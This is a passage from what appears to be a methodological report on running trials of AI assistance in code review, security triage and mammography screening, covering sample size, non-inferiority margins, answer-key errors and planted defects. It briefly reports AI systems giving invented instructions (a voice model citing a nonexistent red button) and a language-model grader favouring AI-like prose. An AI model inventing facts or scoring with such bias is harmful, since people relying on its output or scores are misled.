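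The consequences are easiest to see in an idealised trial, in which each of $R$ reviewers reviews each of $C$ changes both with and without the AI and remembers nothing in between. The variance of the estimated effect is then

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}.$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is how much the AI's effect varies between reviewers, $\sigma_C$ is how much it varies between changes and $\sigma_E$ covers everything else. With invented values of 10, 20 and 50 percentage points, the standard errors are:

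| Reviewers | Changes | Standard error of the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 7.8 points |
| 400 | 8 | 7.1 points |
| 40 | 80 | 2.9 points |

Using ten times as many reviewers barely improves the estimate, because the middle term depends only on the number of changes. With eight changes, the standard error stays above 7 points even with a million reviewers. Using ten times as many changes instead requires the same number of reviews and cuts the standard error by almost two thirds.

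*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result* (Kwon, 2026) reports a result that was significant only before correction for this problem. The preprint compares four automated review pipelines, with no human reviewers, on eight source files containing planted defects. Each pipeline reviewed each file three times, for 24 attempts per pipeline. A pipeline that reconsidered its findings in a second pass named the planted defect in 22 attempts, while a single-pass version did so in 14. Treating all the attempts as independent gives a p-value of 0.017.

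But repeated attempts on the same file mostly had the same outcome. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and pipeline, the pipeline found the defect all three times or not at all. So Kwon repeated the test with the file as the unit. The two-pass pipeline had done better on five files and tied on three. If the two pipelines were equally good, each of the five differences could just as easily have gone the other way. That gives 2^5 = 32 equally likely patterns. All five differences point the same way in two of them, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. In a second comparison, another version of the pipeline had found 18 defects and an outside tool 9. Using the file as the unit raised that p-value from 0.019 to 0.109.

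Another reason to doubt the first result is that the two-pass pipeline had already found 20 defects in its first pass, which used the same stored prompts as the single-pass version. Six of the eight extra detections therefore did not come from the second pass.

Kwon chose the correction after the original analysis and reports both sets of p-values. The corrected ones show that eight files are too few to tell whether the pipelines differ, not that the pipelines are equally good. Kwon calculates that a trial would need 25 files for an 80% chance of detecting a pipeline that does better on 30% of files and never worse, or 12 files if it does better on 60%. Running each pipeline 30 times instead of three would not make up for having too few files. Similarly, having hundreds of people review the same eight changes would not make up for having too few changes.

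### How radiologists handle readers and cases

Radiology has a well-developed design for this, called the multi-reader, multi-case study. In the standard version, perhaps 15 radiologists each read the same few hundred images twice, once with the AI and once without. Half of them start with the AI, and the two sessions are several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Disease is far more common in these images than in a normal working day, because otherwise the radiologists would have too few chances to miss it.

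The analysis splits the variation into parts due to the radiologists, the images, the AI and their combinations. The resulting interval allows for both new radiologists and new images. A small pilot study can estimate each part, and a formula like the one above then shows whether extra money is better spent on more radiologists or more images.

The analysis transfers to code review more easily than the schedule, in which every reviewer sees every case twice. Reading 200 code changes twice, at 20 minutes each, would take a reviewer 133 hours, and people are more likely to remember a bug they found than one X-ray among hundreds. A more practical design gives each change to two different reviewers, one with the tool and one without. The 40 reviewers still do ten reviews each, five in each condition, but together they cover 200 changes. Differences in reviewer skill and in the difficulty of the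 changes cancel out, because every reviewer works in both conditions and every change is reviewed in both. The drawback is that no two reviewers share many changes, so it is hard to tell whether a reviewer is weak or was given harder changes.

### Showing that nothing got worse

Companies often adopt AI to save time and would be content if reviewers missed no more defects than before. A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that a tool meets this standard, because the trial may be too small to detect a decline. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 defects without the tool and 36 of 50 with it. The fall in recall of eight percentage points is not statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 6, so a trial of this size would probably miss even a serious decline.

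In a non-inferiority trial, the experimenter has to show that the tool does not cause an unacceptable loss. Before the trial starts, the experimenter fixes a margin, the largest loss that the company would accept in return for the tool's advantages. The trial succeeds only if the data rule out a larger loss. With a three-point margin, the whole 90% interval has to lie above −3, which leaves a 5% risk of passing a tool whose true loss is three points. An equivalence trial has to rule out a large gain as well as a large loss.

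If recall is really 80% in both arms, the number of defects needed per arm is

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.95}+z_{0.80})^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.03^2}\approx 2{,}200.$$

Here $p$ is the recall and $\delta$ is the margin. The two $z$ values are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a tool that is as good as no tool. The required number falls quickly as the margin grows, to about 790 for a margin of five percentage points and 200 for ten.

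These are independent defects and don't include harmless changes. If one change in ten were defective, each arm would need 22,000 changes. Clustering by reviewer raises the number again. With ten defects per reviewer and $\rho=0.2$, a trial that keeps each person in one arm would need about 1,230 reviewers in total. A trial in which everyone works in both arms would need about 350, under the same optimistic assumptions as before. Few companies have that many reviewers, so most trials of this kind will need a wider margin or more defects per reviewer.

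Choosing the non-inferiority margin requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics. If recall drops from 80% to 77%, experts miss 23 defects per hundred instead of 20, which may be acceptable for an internal website but not for an insulin pump. Experimenters have to set the margin in advance, because almost any result can pass if they choose the margin afterwards. A large trial can also show that a tool is both non-inferior and significantly worse, for example when the margin is 3 percentage points and the confidence interval for the change in recall runs from −2 to −0.5 points.

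Carelessness is more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial than in a trial meant to show a benefit, because anything that makes the arms look alike helps the tool to pass, whereas in a benefit trial it counts against the tool. The arms will look alike if control reviewers secretly use AI, or if the defects are so obvious that everybody finds them. It is therefore worth including defects that unaided experts are known to miss fairly often, and repeating the analysis with only those people who kept to their assigned condition.

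### When nobody misses anything

Sometimes a trial records no failures. If each of $n$ independent defects has the same probability $p$ of being missed, the chance of no misses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives $p\approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. A reviewer who catches all 60 defects in a trial may still have a true miss rate of up to 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 defects with no misses.

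The rule of three assumes that observations are independent. One of Kwon's pipelines made 178 claims about the code, and the automated scorer judged none of them wrong, so the rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/178, or 1.7%. Kwon attributes a figure of 2.1% to the same rule, but that is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. Kwon also declines to treat it as a true upper limit, partly because the claims were not independent: they came from only eight files, about 22 per file. If claims about the same file had a correlation of 0.2, the 178 claims would be worth about 34 independent ones, and the limit would be closer to 9%.

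### A field trial with 106,000 women

MASAI, a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, shows how many cases a non-inferiority trial in live work can need. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised cases rather than radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

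In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026) reports that in the other arm, the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 were read by two radiologists. One radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The trial therefore tested whether AI could replace the second reader in most cases, and it can't show whether a single radiologist reads better with AI than without.

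The investigators chose interval cancer as the main outcome, meaning breast cancer that screening had not detected and that was diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. It is the nearest thing in screening to an escaped defect, although some interval cancers will have grown only after the mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. These counts were not enough to judge the effect of AI, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and the counts leave out cancers that the radiologists missed.

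There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Given the size of each arm, these rates imply about 82 and 93 cases, so the main result of a trial with almost 106,000 participants depends on about 175 events. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and a rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from 35% lower to 19% higher.

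The trial made a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it did not show that AI reduces them, because the confidence interval includes the possibility of no change. A 19% rise would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women. Anyone who would accept that rise in exchange for the saving in radiologists' time can regard the AI arm as non-inferior, but someone who would accept a rise of only 10% cannot.

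Other results favoured the AI arm. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 73.8% in the control arm, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. It was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a significant difference. Specificity (the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both arms. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. However, sensitivity is a weaker measure than the interval-cancer rate because it also rises when screening finds more harmless cancers.

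A software company could copy this design by randomly assigning code changes to two human reviewers or to one reviewer with AI, and counting the defects found over the next two years. If defects were as rare as interval cancers, the company would need a similar number of changes.

### The case for small studies that describe

Some researchers think that tests of this kind are the wrong goal for studies of AI assistance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. All ten tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a language model from 2024, and the other five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without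 it completed all three days on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants do at each stage and which mistakes they make. They add that regulators and designers do not currently face a yes-or-no decision that depends on a single number.

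Their observations do include problems that a success rate would not have shown. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the main study, participants complained that o1's long answers slowed the work down. A company could learn as much by watching eight code reviewers use a new tool. If five of them skip every file the AI hasn't commented on, the company has found a way that defects could be missed and can redesign the tool before paying for a large trial.

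But differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants and assign them at random, not to give up on measurement. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results "consistent with" an improvement, which is still a comparison between the two groups, and the results are also consistent with no effect. Three successes against one gives a p-value of 0.52, and even four against one would give 0.21. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. And some decisions about safety work are yes-or-no, such as whether to stop using a second reviewer.

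The study's rule of thumb for sample size also gives too few people to detect rare successes reliably. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the group with AI should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that a user gives up after a failure. A 1% probability would then call for 100 people, which they treat as enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. A 95% chance requires about 300 people, by the rule of three. The researchers concede that a larger study is better, other things being equal.

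*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite position on sample size. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early studies set precedents, and suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available. With 80% power, this requires roughly 170 to 300 independent participants per arm. Testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as junior and senior reviewers, takes about four times as many. The paper also recommends collecting screen recordings, interviews and commentary from participants as they work, and prefers reporting effect sizes with intervals to labelling results "significant" or "not significant".

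The two positions are compatible if each kind of study is used only for claims it can support. A handful of participants may be enough to show that a tool can lead an expert to overlook a defect, since this takes only one clear observation. Showing that such misses are rare, or no more common than without the tool, requires the hundreds or thousands of defects calculated above.

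## Scoring the quality of the work

Adding experts and cases makes the estimated miss rate more precise, but it can't correct a faulty answer key. If the key leaves out the defects that the AI overlooks, even a trial with thousands of reviews won't show that people using the AI overlook them too.

### Where an answer key comes from

The answer key usually comes from a panel of experts. Two or more specialists examine the material separately, with far more time than the participants will get, and then resolve their disagreements. They shouldn't use the AI system under test, and they should finish before they see any participant's work. Even a good panel misses some defects, so participants may report real ones that are not in the key. The panel has to judge these extra reports too, or the experimenter will count correct findings as false alarms. It has to do this without knowing which arm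 the reports came from.

With software, the experimenter can also run the code. Tests check whether it does what it should, and exploits (working attacks) check whether an intruder could abuse it. Both can miss defects that nobody thought to check for. Later events, such as a breach or a crash, can reveal more defects, as interval cancers did in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but they take time to happen and never reveal every defect. An experimenter who plants defects knows about those from the start, but the code may contain others.

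*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) compares three ways to score the security of code. Human reviewers understand what a program is for, but they are expensive and can disagree. Language models are cheap but may invent flaws. Static analysis, in which a program checks source code against fixed rules without running it, gives the same result every time but can't take account of context. Egli and Balebako chose static analysis for their framework because it is repeatable. However, a repeatable tool also misses the same flaws every time. If an AI coding assistant runs the same tool before it suggests code, the AI-assisted group will do best on the flaws that the tool detects.

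### What errors in the key do to the result

Wrong entries in the key usually make the arms look more alike. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 code changes contain a real defect, and that the panel wrongly marks 1% of the harmless changes as defective. The key then lists about 20 defects, half of them false. Suppose also that AI cuts the true miss rate from 20% to 10%, and that reviewers in both arms report 5% of harmless changes, so they are scored as missing 95% of the false defects. Against this key, the miss rate falls from 57.5% to 52.5%, so the measured benefit is half the true one. The same error would also make a real decline look half as large, which could let a harmful tool pass a non-inferiority trial.

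Omissions from the answer key distort the comparison more when the AI also misses the omitted defects. Suppose the material contains 50 defects and the panel, which used the same AI to prepare the key, left out the 10 that the AI can't detect. Reviewers in both arms find 32 of the 40 listed defects. Those without AI also find 5 of the unlisted ones, while those with AI find none. Measured recall is 80% in both arms, but true recall is 74% without AI and 64% with it. The key also causes the unaided reviewers' five additional correct findings to be scored as false alarms.

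### Patches that pass the tests and fix nothing

The vulnerability-patching experiment in *Helpful or Harmful?* shows how the choice of test can change the result. Participants must find and repair a security flaw in a Python file, with or without a language model. They can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. When they submit the patch, the experimenters run hidden tests that try other attacks on the same weakness. A patch counts as secure only if it passes every test, and as a "fake fix" if it passes the visible functional tests but fails a security test. The experimenters also checked that known correct patches pass the hidden tests and that the unpatched code fails them.

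The only results so far come from a pilot in which eight PhD students each did two tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, and two without it. They had 20 minutes per task.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed functional and security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
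| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The students did slightly better without the model on the functional tests, but slightly better with it when the security tests also counted. Each difference amounts to one submission. The experimenters had expected more fake fixes with the model, but found none with it and two without it. This is weak evidence, because if the model made no difference and the submissions were independent, both fake fixes would land in the same arm about half the time. The planned main study has 60 freelance developers and a 30-minute limit.

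Egli and Balebako recommend assessing code's security only if the code works, since a program that does nothing has nothing to attack. In a randomised trial, this rule can leave two groups that are no longer comparable, because AI may change which developers deliver working code. Suppose each arm has 100 developers. Without AI, 40 deliver a working patch and 4 of those are fake fixes (10%). With AI, 70 deliver a working patch and 14 are fake fixes (20%). AI seems to make the working patches less secure, but many of the extra 30 developers may be weaker ones who would have delivered nothing without it.

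Reporting the outcomes for all 100 developers is safer. Secure patches rise from 36 to 56, fake fixes rise from 4 to 14, and failures fall from 60 to 30. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a fake fix is than a failure. It could be a lot worse, because after a failure the team still knows the vulnerability is open.

### Asking the next developer

Code can pass every test and still be so confusing that the next person to change it breaks something. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two phases with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, each new participant received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

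The researchers measured how long the second developers took, how much of the code their tests covered, how productive they felt and how the code scored on CodeHealth. CodeHealth is a scale from 1 to 10 on which code loses points for features that make it hard to maintain, such as deeply nested logic. They found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between programs written with and without AI. A Bayesian analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was small at most and highly uncertain. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI.

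Random assignment makes the second-phase developers comparable, but the first-phase developers used AI only if they already preferred to. Differences between programs written with and without AI could therefore come partly from the developers who wrote them. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java proficiency and habitual use of AI, which helps only with those differences. They also passed on only valid solutions, so if AI led some first-phase developers to submit broken programs, the second phase would not show it.

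The time and CodeHealth measures also need caution. Many participants took breaks, and the researchers largely replaced the recorded times with participants' own estimates. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company behind CodeHealth. The study dates from late 2024, before coding agents became common, and it did not set out to count dangerous faults. A version for safety-critical code could also assign AI at random in the first phase and then count the faults that developers introduce in the second.

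### People who grade, and models that grade

Scoring incident reports and hazard lists takes judgement, and graders who know which ones had AI help may mark them more generously or more harshly. The experimenter should remove tool names and formatting, mix the reports from the two arms and have the same graders mark both. AI-written prose is often easy to recognise, so it helps to reduce every report to a plain list of claims before grading. Afterwards, the experimenter can check whether the blinding failed by asking the graders to guess which arm each report came from and seeing whether they are right much more than half the time.

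Two graders should mark at least a sample of the work independently. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading when serious errors are rare. Suppose each of them finds a serious error in 10 of 100 reports, but they agree on only 5 of those. They still agree on 90 reports, because both pass 85 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa_{\text{C}}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44,$$

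where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these graders are much less reliable than 90% suggests.

Weighting defects by severity can reverse a trial's result. Suppose a document has 20 minor defects and 5 serious ones. A reviewer without AI misses 8 minor defects and 1 serious one, and a reviewer with AI misses 2 of each. The overall miss rate falls from 36% to 16%, but the number of serious misses doubles. If a serious defect is more than six times as harmful as a minor one, the reviewer with AI did worse. The panel should therefore rate the severity of each defect before the trial starts, and the results should show serious misses separately.

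A language model can grade thousands of reports cheaply, but it may give higher scores to reports that resemble its own writing. Suppose two analysts each include eight of the required facts. One pastes in full sentences from an AI assistant, and the grader recognises 95% of the facts. The other writes in shorthand, and the grader recognises 80%. Their expected scores are 7.6 and 6.4, which looks like a 19% advantage for AI although the content is equally good. Human graders can check for this bias by marking a random sample of reports from each arm and comparing the language model's error rates in the two arms. A difference between those rates can bias the result even if the average error rate is low.

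### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

This problem could affect Microsoft's early trials of Security Copilot, its own AI assistant for security analysts. Microsoft says its Office of the Chief Economist ran the trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of 149 novices and then 147 security professionals. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and an email fraud, with or without Copilot. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of the incident.

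On the multiple-choice questions, the professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 with Copilot and 9.07 without it, a gain of 7% that was narrowly significant (p = 0.04). Nearly all of the gain came from the questions about scripts. The effect on the summaries was much larger. Security experts had listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many each summary contained. The average was 6.95 with Copilot and 4.67 without, a gain of 49%. The professionals therefore left out 54% of the key facts with Copilot and 69% without.

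Participants could paste Copilot's summary into their answer, so the score partly measures Copilot alone. The researchers also did not ask the grading model to check for unfounded claims, so a summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones would have scored higher than one with six correct facts and none invented. In a real incident, an invented fact could send the response team to the wrong machine.

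The novices' results show how sensitive such scores can be. Edelman and colleagues report that novices with Copilot answered 35% more multiple-choice questions correctly and included 80% more key facts. They say they revised an earlier draft, changing the rules for excluding participants and improving the questions given to the grading model. Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, gives 44% and 151% for what seems to be the same trial, probably from before the revision. Both versions show gains, but the estimated gain in key facts nearly halved.

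A later Microsoft trial shows the effect of the question format. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave 181 freelancers problems with sign-ins, device policies and faulty devices. These are the average scores as a share of the available points:

| Type of question | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 45% | 50% | 12% (not significant) |
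| Select all that apply | 68% | 83% | 22% |
| Free text | 22% | 55% | 146% |

Bono and Xu conclude that Copilot helps most with complex tasks. That may be true, but free text was also the only format that a language model graded and the only one in which participants could submit well-written AI prose as an answer. The trial can't separate these explanations. The "select all" scores have a different weakness, because each option counted as its own true-or-false question. One question listed seven users, two of whom belonged in the answer, so somebody who selected nobody would have scored five out of seven, or 71%. Credit for easy negatives can therefore hide missed answers, as it does when code review is scored by overall accuracy.

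### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports a more recent trial of incident work in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). It randomly assigned 148 people, all with experience in security operations or incident response, to work with or without Dropzone AI, which investigates alerts. Each participant handled two simulated alerts, one about access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and one about failed logins to Microsoft accounts. The control group used two ordinary monitoring tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

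The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) counted an answer as accurate if the participant correctly decided whether the alert needed further action. The researchers also scored completeness against seven criteria taken from expert-written model answers, and gave no partial credit. On the storage alert, 97% of participants were accurate with AI and 68% without. On the login alert, 85% were accurate with AI and 63% without. Participants with AI were also 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the login alert.

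The gaps are 29 and 22 percentage points, which the Alliance advertises as "22–29% more accurate". Its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) gives them in the opposite order, and Virtualization Review reports the control group's accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The Alliance's figures are more credible because they match its headline, but a table of right and wrong answers in each group would remove the doubt.

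Even a 29-point gap is weak evidence about miss rates in general. Each alert has one correct answer, so it can be used to measure either misses or false alarms, but not both. If both alerts needed action, an analyst who escalated everything would have scored 100%. Two alerts are also a tiny sample of cases, however many analysts take part. Completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second without AI and by 16% with it. The Alliance attributes this to fatigue, but the second alert may instead have been harder to document. Giving half the participants the alerts in reverse order would separate the two explanations.

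Dropzone AI supported the project and is a corporate member of the Alliance, and the press release presents the report as coming from both organisations. The Alliance says that its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. This arrangement is more independent than the Microsoft trials, in which Microsoft's own staff tested its product. But the results could still be biased if the two alerts happened to suit Dropzone's system.

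### Defects that nobody looks for

In live work, a defect usually enters the records only if someone looks for it or something breaks. AI assistance can change how hard people look, which makes the records misleading. Suppose that 40 defects escape in each arm of a trial. Colleagues later recheck half of the code from the control arm, but only a quarter of the code from the AI arm, which they trust more. They record 20 escaped defects without AI and 10 with it, so AI seems to have halved the number. AI can also seem to increase the number if the AI arm gets a tool that scans old code, because the tool finds escaped defects that would otherwise go unrecorded.

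*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses data from METR's trial with 16 experienced developers, which recorded the time spent repairing each pull request after a reviewer had sent it back. The average was 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repair time is the closest proxy for escaped defects in the data, but it covers only the faults that reviewers noticed. If reviewers found the AI-assisted code easier to skim, they might have sent back too little of it.

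The remedy is to look equally hard for errors in both arms. Lijo recommends an independent audit of the finished work by people who don't know which arm it came from. Auditing everything may be impractical, but a random sample is enough to estimate the total. If analysts in one arm close 1,000 alerts, and auditors investigate a random 100 of them and find 3 real attacks, the estimate is 30 missed attacks. The 95% interval is wide, from about 6 to 85, but the estimate doesn't depend on how suspicious colleagues happened to be.

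### Time saved and defects let through

A time saving means little unless the trial also reports the errors that participants missed, and participants' impressions can't replace measurements of time or errors. Edelman and colleagues found that novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer than they did.

Microsoft's researchers tried to combine speed and accuracy in one number. They used the control group to estimate how working time varies with accuracy, predicted how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, and compared this with the time the Copilot group took. The estimate is flawed because it compares different people. In Bono and Xu's multiple-choice questions, slower control participants were less accurate, probably because those who knew the answer replied immediately. The method therefore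 predicts that the control group would have needed less time to be more accurate, but the same person trying harder would not finish sooner.

Lijo keeps the two measures apart. Let $T_B$ be the time a task takes without AI and $T_A$ the time with it. Let $D_B$ and $D_A$ be 1 if the finished work contains a defect that an audit would find, and 0 if not. Time saved ($\tau$) and excess escaped defects ($\delta$) are then

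$$\tau=1-\frac{E[T_A]}{E[T_B]},\qquad \delta=P(D_A=1)-P(D_B=1).$$

If AI saves time without letting more defects through, or lets fewer through without costing time, the choice is easy. Otherwise it depends on how much an escaped defect costs. Lijo calculates the break-even defect cost, at which the time saved exactly pays for the extra defects:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\tau\,E[T_B]}{\delta}.$$

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each extra defect. The tool is worth using only if an escaped defect takes less time than that to fix. Readers who know how long defects take to fix in their own work can decide for themselves, without relying on anyone else's severity weights.

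The break-even figure should be reported with an interval. If there could plausibly be between 1 and 5 extra defects per 100 tasks, the figure ranges from 360 to 1,800 minutes. The definition also treats all defects alike, so safety-critical work would need a separate calculation for serious ones. Some consequences, such as a patient's death, can't sensibly be converted into minutes.

Lijo could apply the measure to published results in one case, where business consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some training in its use, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% got it right. The break-even point is about 47 minutes lost per wrong answer, about 9 minutes more than the whole task took without AI.

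Lijo also offers a model of why over-trust looks good on the clock. A worker receives an AI draft that contains a defect with probability $q$ and checks it for $V$ minutes. If there is a defect, the probability of finding it in that time is $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find one. Repairing a defect costs $R$ minutes, and letting it escape costs $c$. It pays to keep checking until another minute costs as much as it is expected to save, which gives

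$$V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q\,(c-R)}{\kappa}.$$

With Lijo's values of $\kappa=5$, $R=10$ and $c=600$, a worker who knows that 20% of an AI's drafts are defective checks each draft for 15.8 minutes and lets a defect through in 0.85% of them. A worker who wrongly believes that only 2% are defective checks for 4.3 minutes and lets a defect through in 8.5%. The over-trusting worker spends about 12 fewer minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft compared with the first worker when each escaped defect is counted as 600 lost minutes.

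In the model, a worker with accurate beliefs has an escaped-defect rate of 0.85% whether the AI's error rate is 20% or 5%, because a better AI justifies less checking. Until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, improving the AI saves time but does not reduce escaped defects.

These results rest on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one defect that matters.
- A defect that the worker has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in each further minute of checking. In practice, a reviewer who doesn't understand a type of attack may never find the flaw, however long they look.
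- Repairs always work, so there are no fake fixes.
- The worker chooses the checking time that minimises the total cost, including the cost of defects that escape. In many companies, somebody else pays that cost, and then even a worker with no illusions about the AI may check too little.
- The worker fixes the checking time in advance and doesn't stop at the first defect.

The exact numbers depend on all five, but Lijo proves that over-trust never lengthens the work or reduces escaped defects, whatever the pattern of detection. The proof compares over-trusting users with well-informed users of the same AI, so it does not show that over-trusting users do worse than people without AI.

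Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked 40 financial briefs and could look up the correct figures in company filings. 30% of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that the rate was 3%, it let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40 briefs and checked nothing in 29. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

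This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from one model whose instructions stated the costs. Human reviewers might check because of habit or professional pride, or skip checks because they are tired. The consultants' results are also ambiguous, since people who trusted GPT-4 too much and people who didn't care about the exercise would both have been faster and more often wrong. Lijo suggests distinguishing these explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants how often the AI errs on the task.

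## Planting known defects in the material

Planting defects lets the experimenter measure the miss rate, because the experimenter knows how many there are to find. If the experimenter plants 50 defects in the code and reviewers report 40 of them, the miss rate for planted defects is 20%.

Planted defects can also help to estimate how many real defects the code contains, but the estimate is accurate only if the two kinds are about equally easy to find. Suppose the same reviewers, who found 80% of the planted defects, also report 12 real ones. If they find real defects at the same rate, the code had 12/0.8 = 15 and three remain. If they find only 40% of real defects, the code had 30 and 18 remain.

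### Building a seeded review task

The experimenter first chooses between real past defects and new ones. The advantage of past defects is that someone made them by accident and they got into the program. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues took their defects from Apache Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. They looked up bug fixes in the project's records and traced each corrected line back to the change that had last touched it, which had probably introduced the bug. This flagged 590 of 6,839 changes. After they removed doubtful cases, such as changes made after someone had reported the bug, 261 remained. They dropped old and large changes and picked seven that a reviewer could understand without reading other files. Five had known defects and two had none.

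New defects let the experimenter control what goes wrong and where, and they have no published fixes. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, wrote 48 issues into twelve small programs. They avoided issues that were too obvious, such as bugs that crash the program, and roughly matched the mix an earlier study had found in real reviews. In that study, only 23% of issues affected what the code did, and the rest concerned matters like structure and documentation. A trial of safety-critical review would need a much larger share of defects that affect behaviour, with a range of severities among them.

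The type of defect planted can affect how good the AI looks. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's language model, found all five textbook bugs in every run, including an off-by-one error and a mishandled leap year. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that required knowledge of the field to recognise. In one rate-interpolation function, all five runs objected to an assumption about sorting but missed that the interpolation method was wrong. Each set had only five bugs, but a trial that planted only textbook bugs would clearly make the AI look better than it is.

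A pilot shows whether the defects are too easy or too hard. Most should be ones that some participants find and others miss, because a defect that everybody finds or everybody misses can't reveal a difference between arms. None of the 20 graduate students in Yu and colleagues' pilot found the defects in three of the changes, which involved hexadecimal and octal numbers. The researchers kept these changes for variety but gave them only to people with at least a year's experience. Even so, none of the three participants who received the hardest set in the main experiment found a known defect.

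The material may also contain defects that nobody intended. Tufano and colleagues had two of their team and an outside developer review each program before planting anything. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) used a clean and a seeded version of each of twelve small programming tasks, and had an expert check both. All 24 versions passed automated verification. An AI auditor then identified 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions. Such pairs show whether a reviewer is reacting to the defect or to something else about the program. In a human trial, each reviewer should see only one version of a pair, because comparing the two would reveal the defect.

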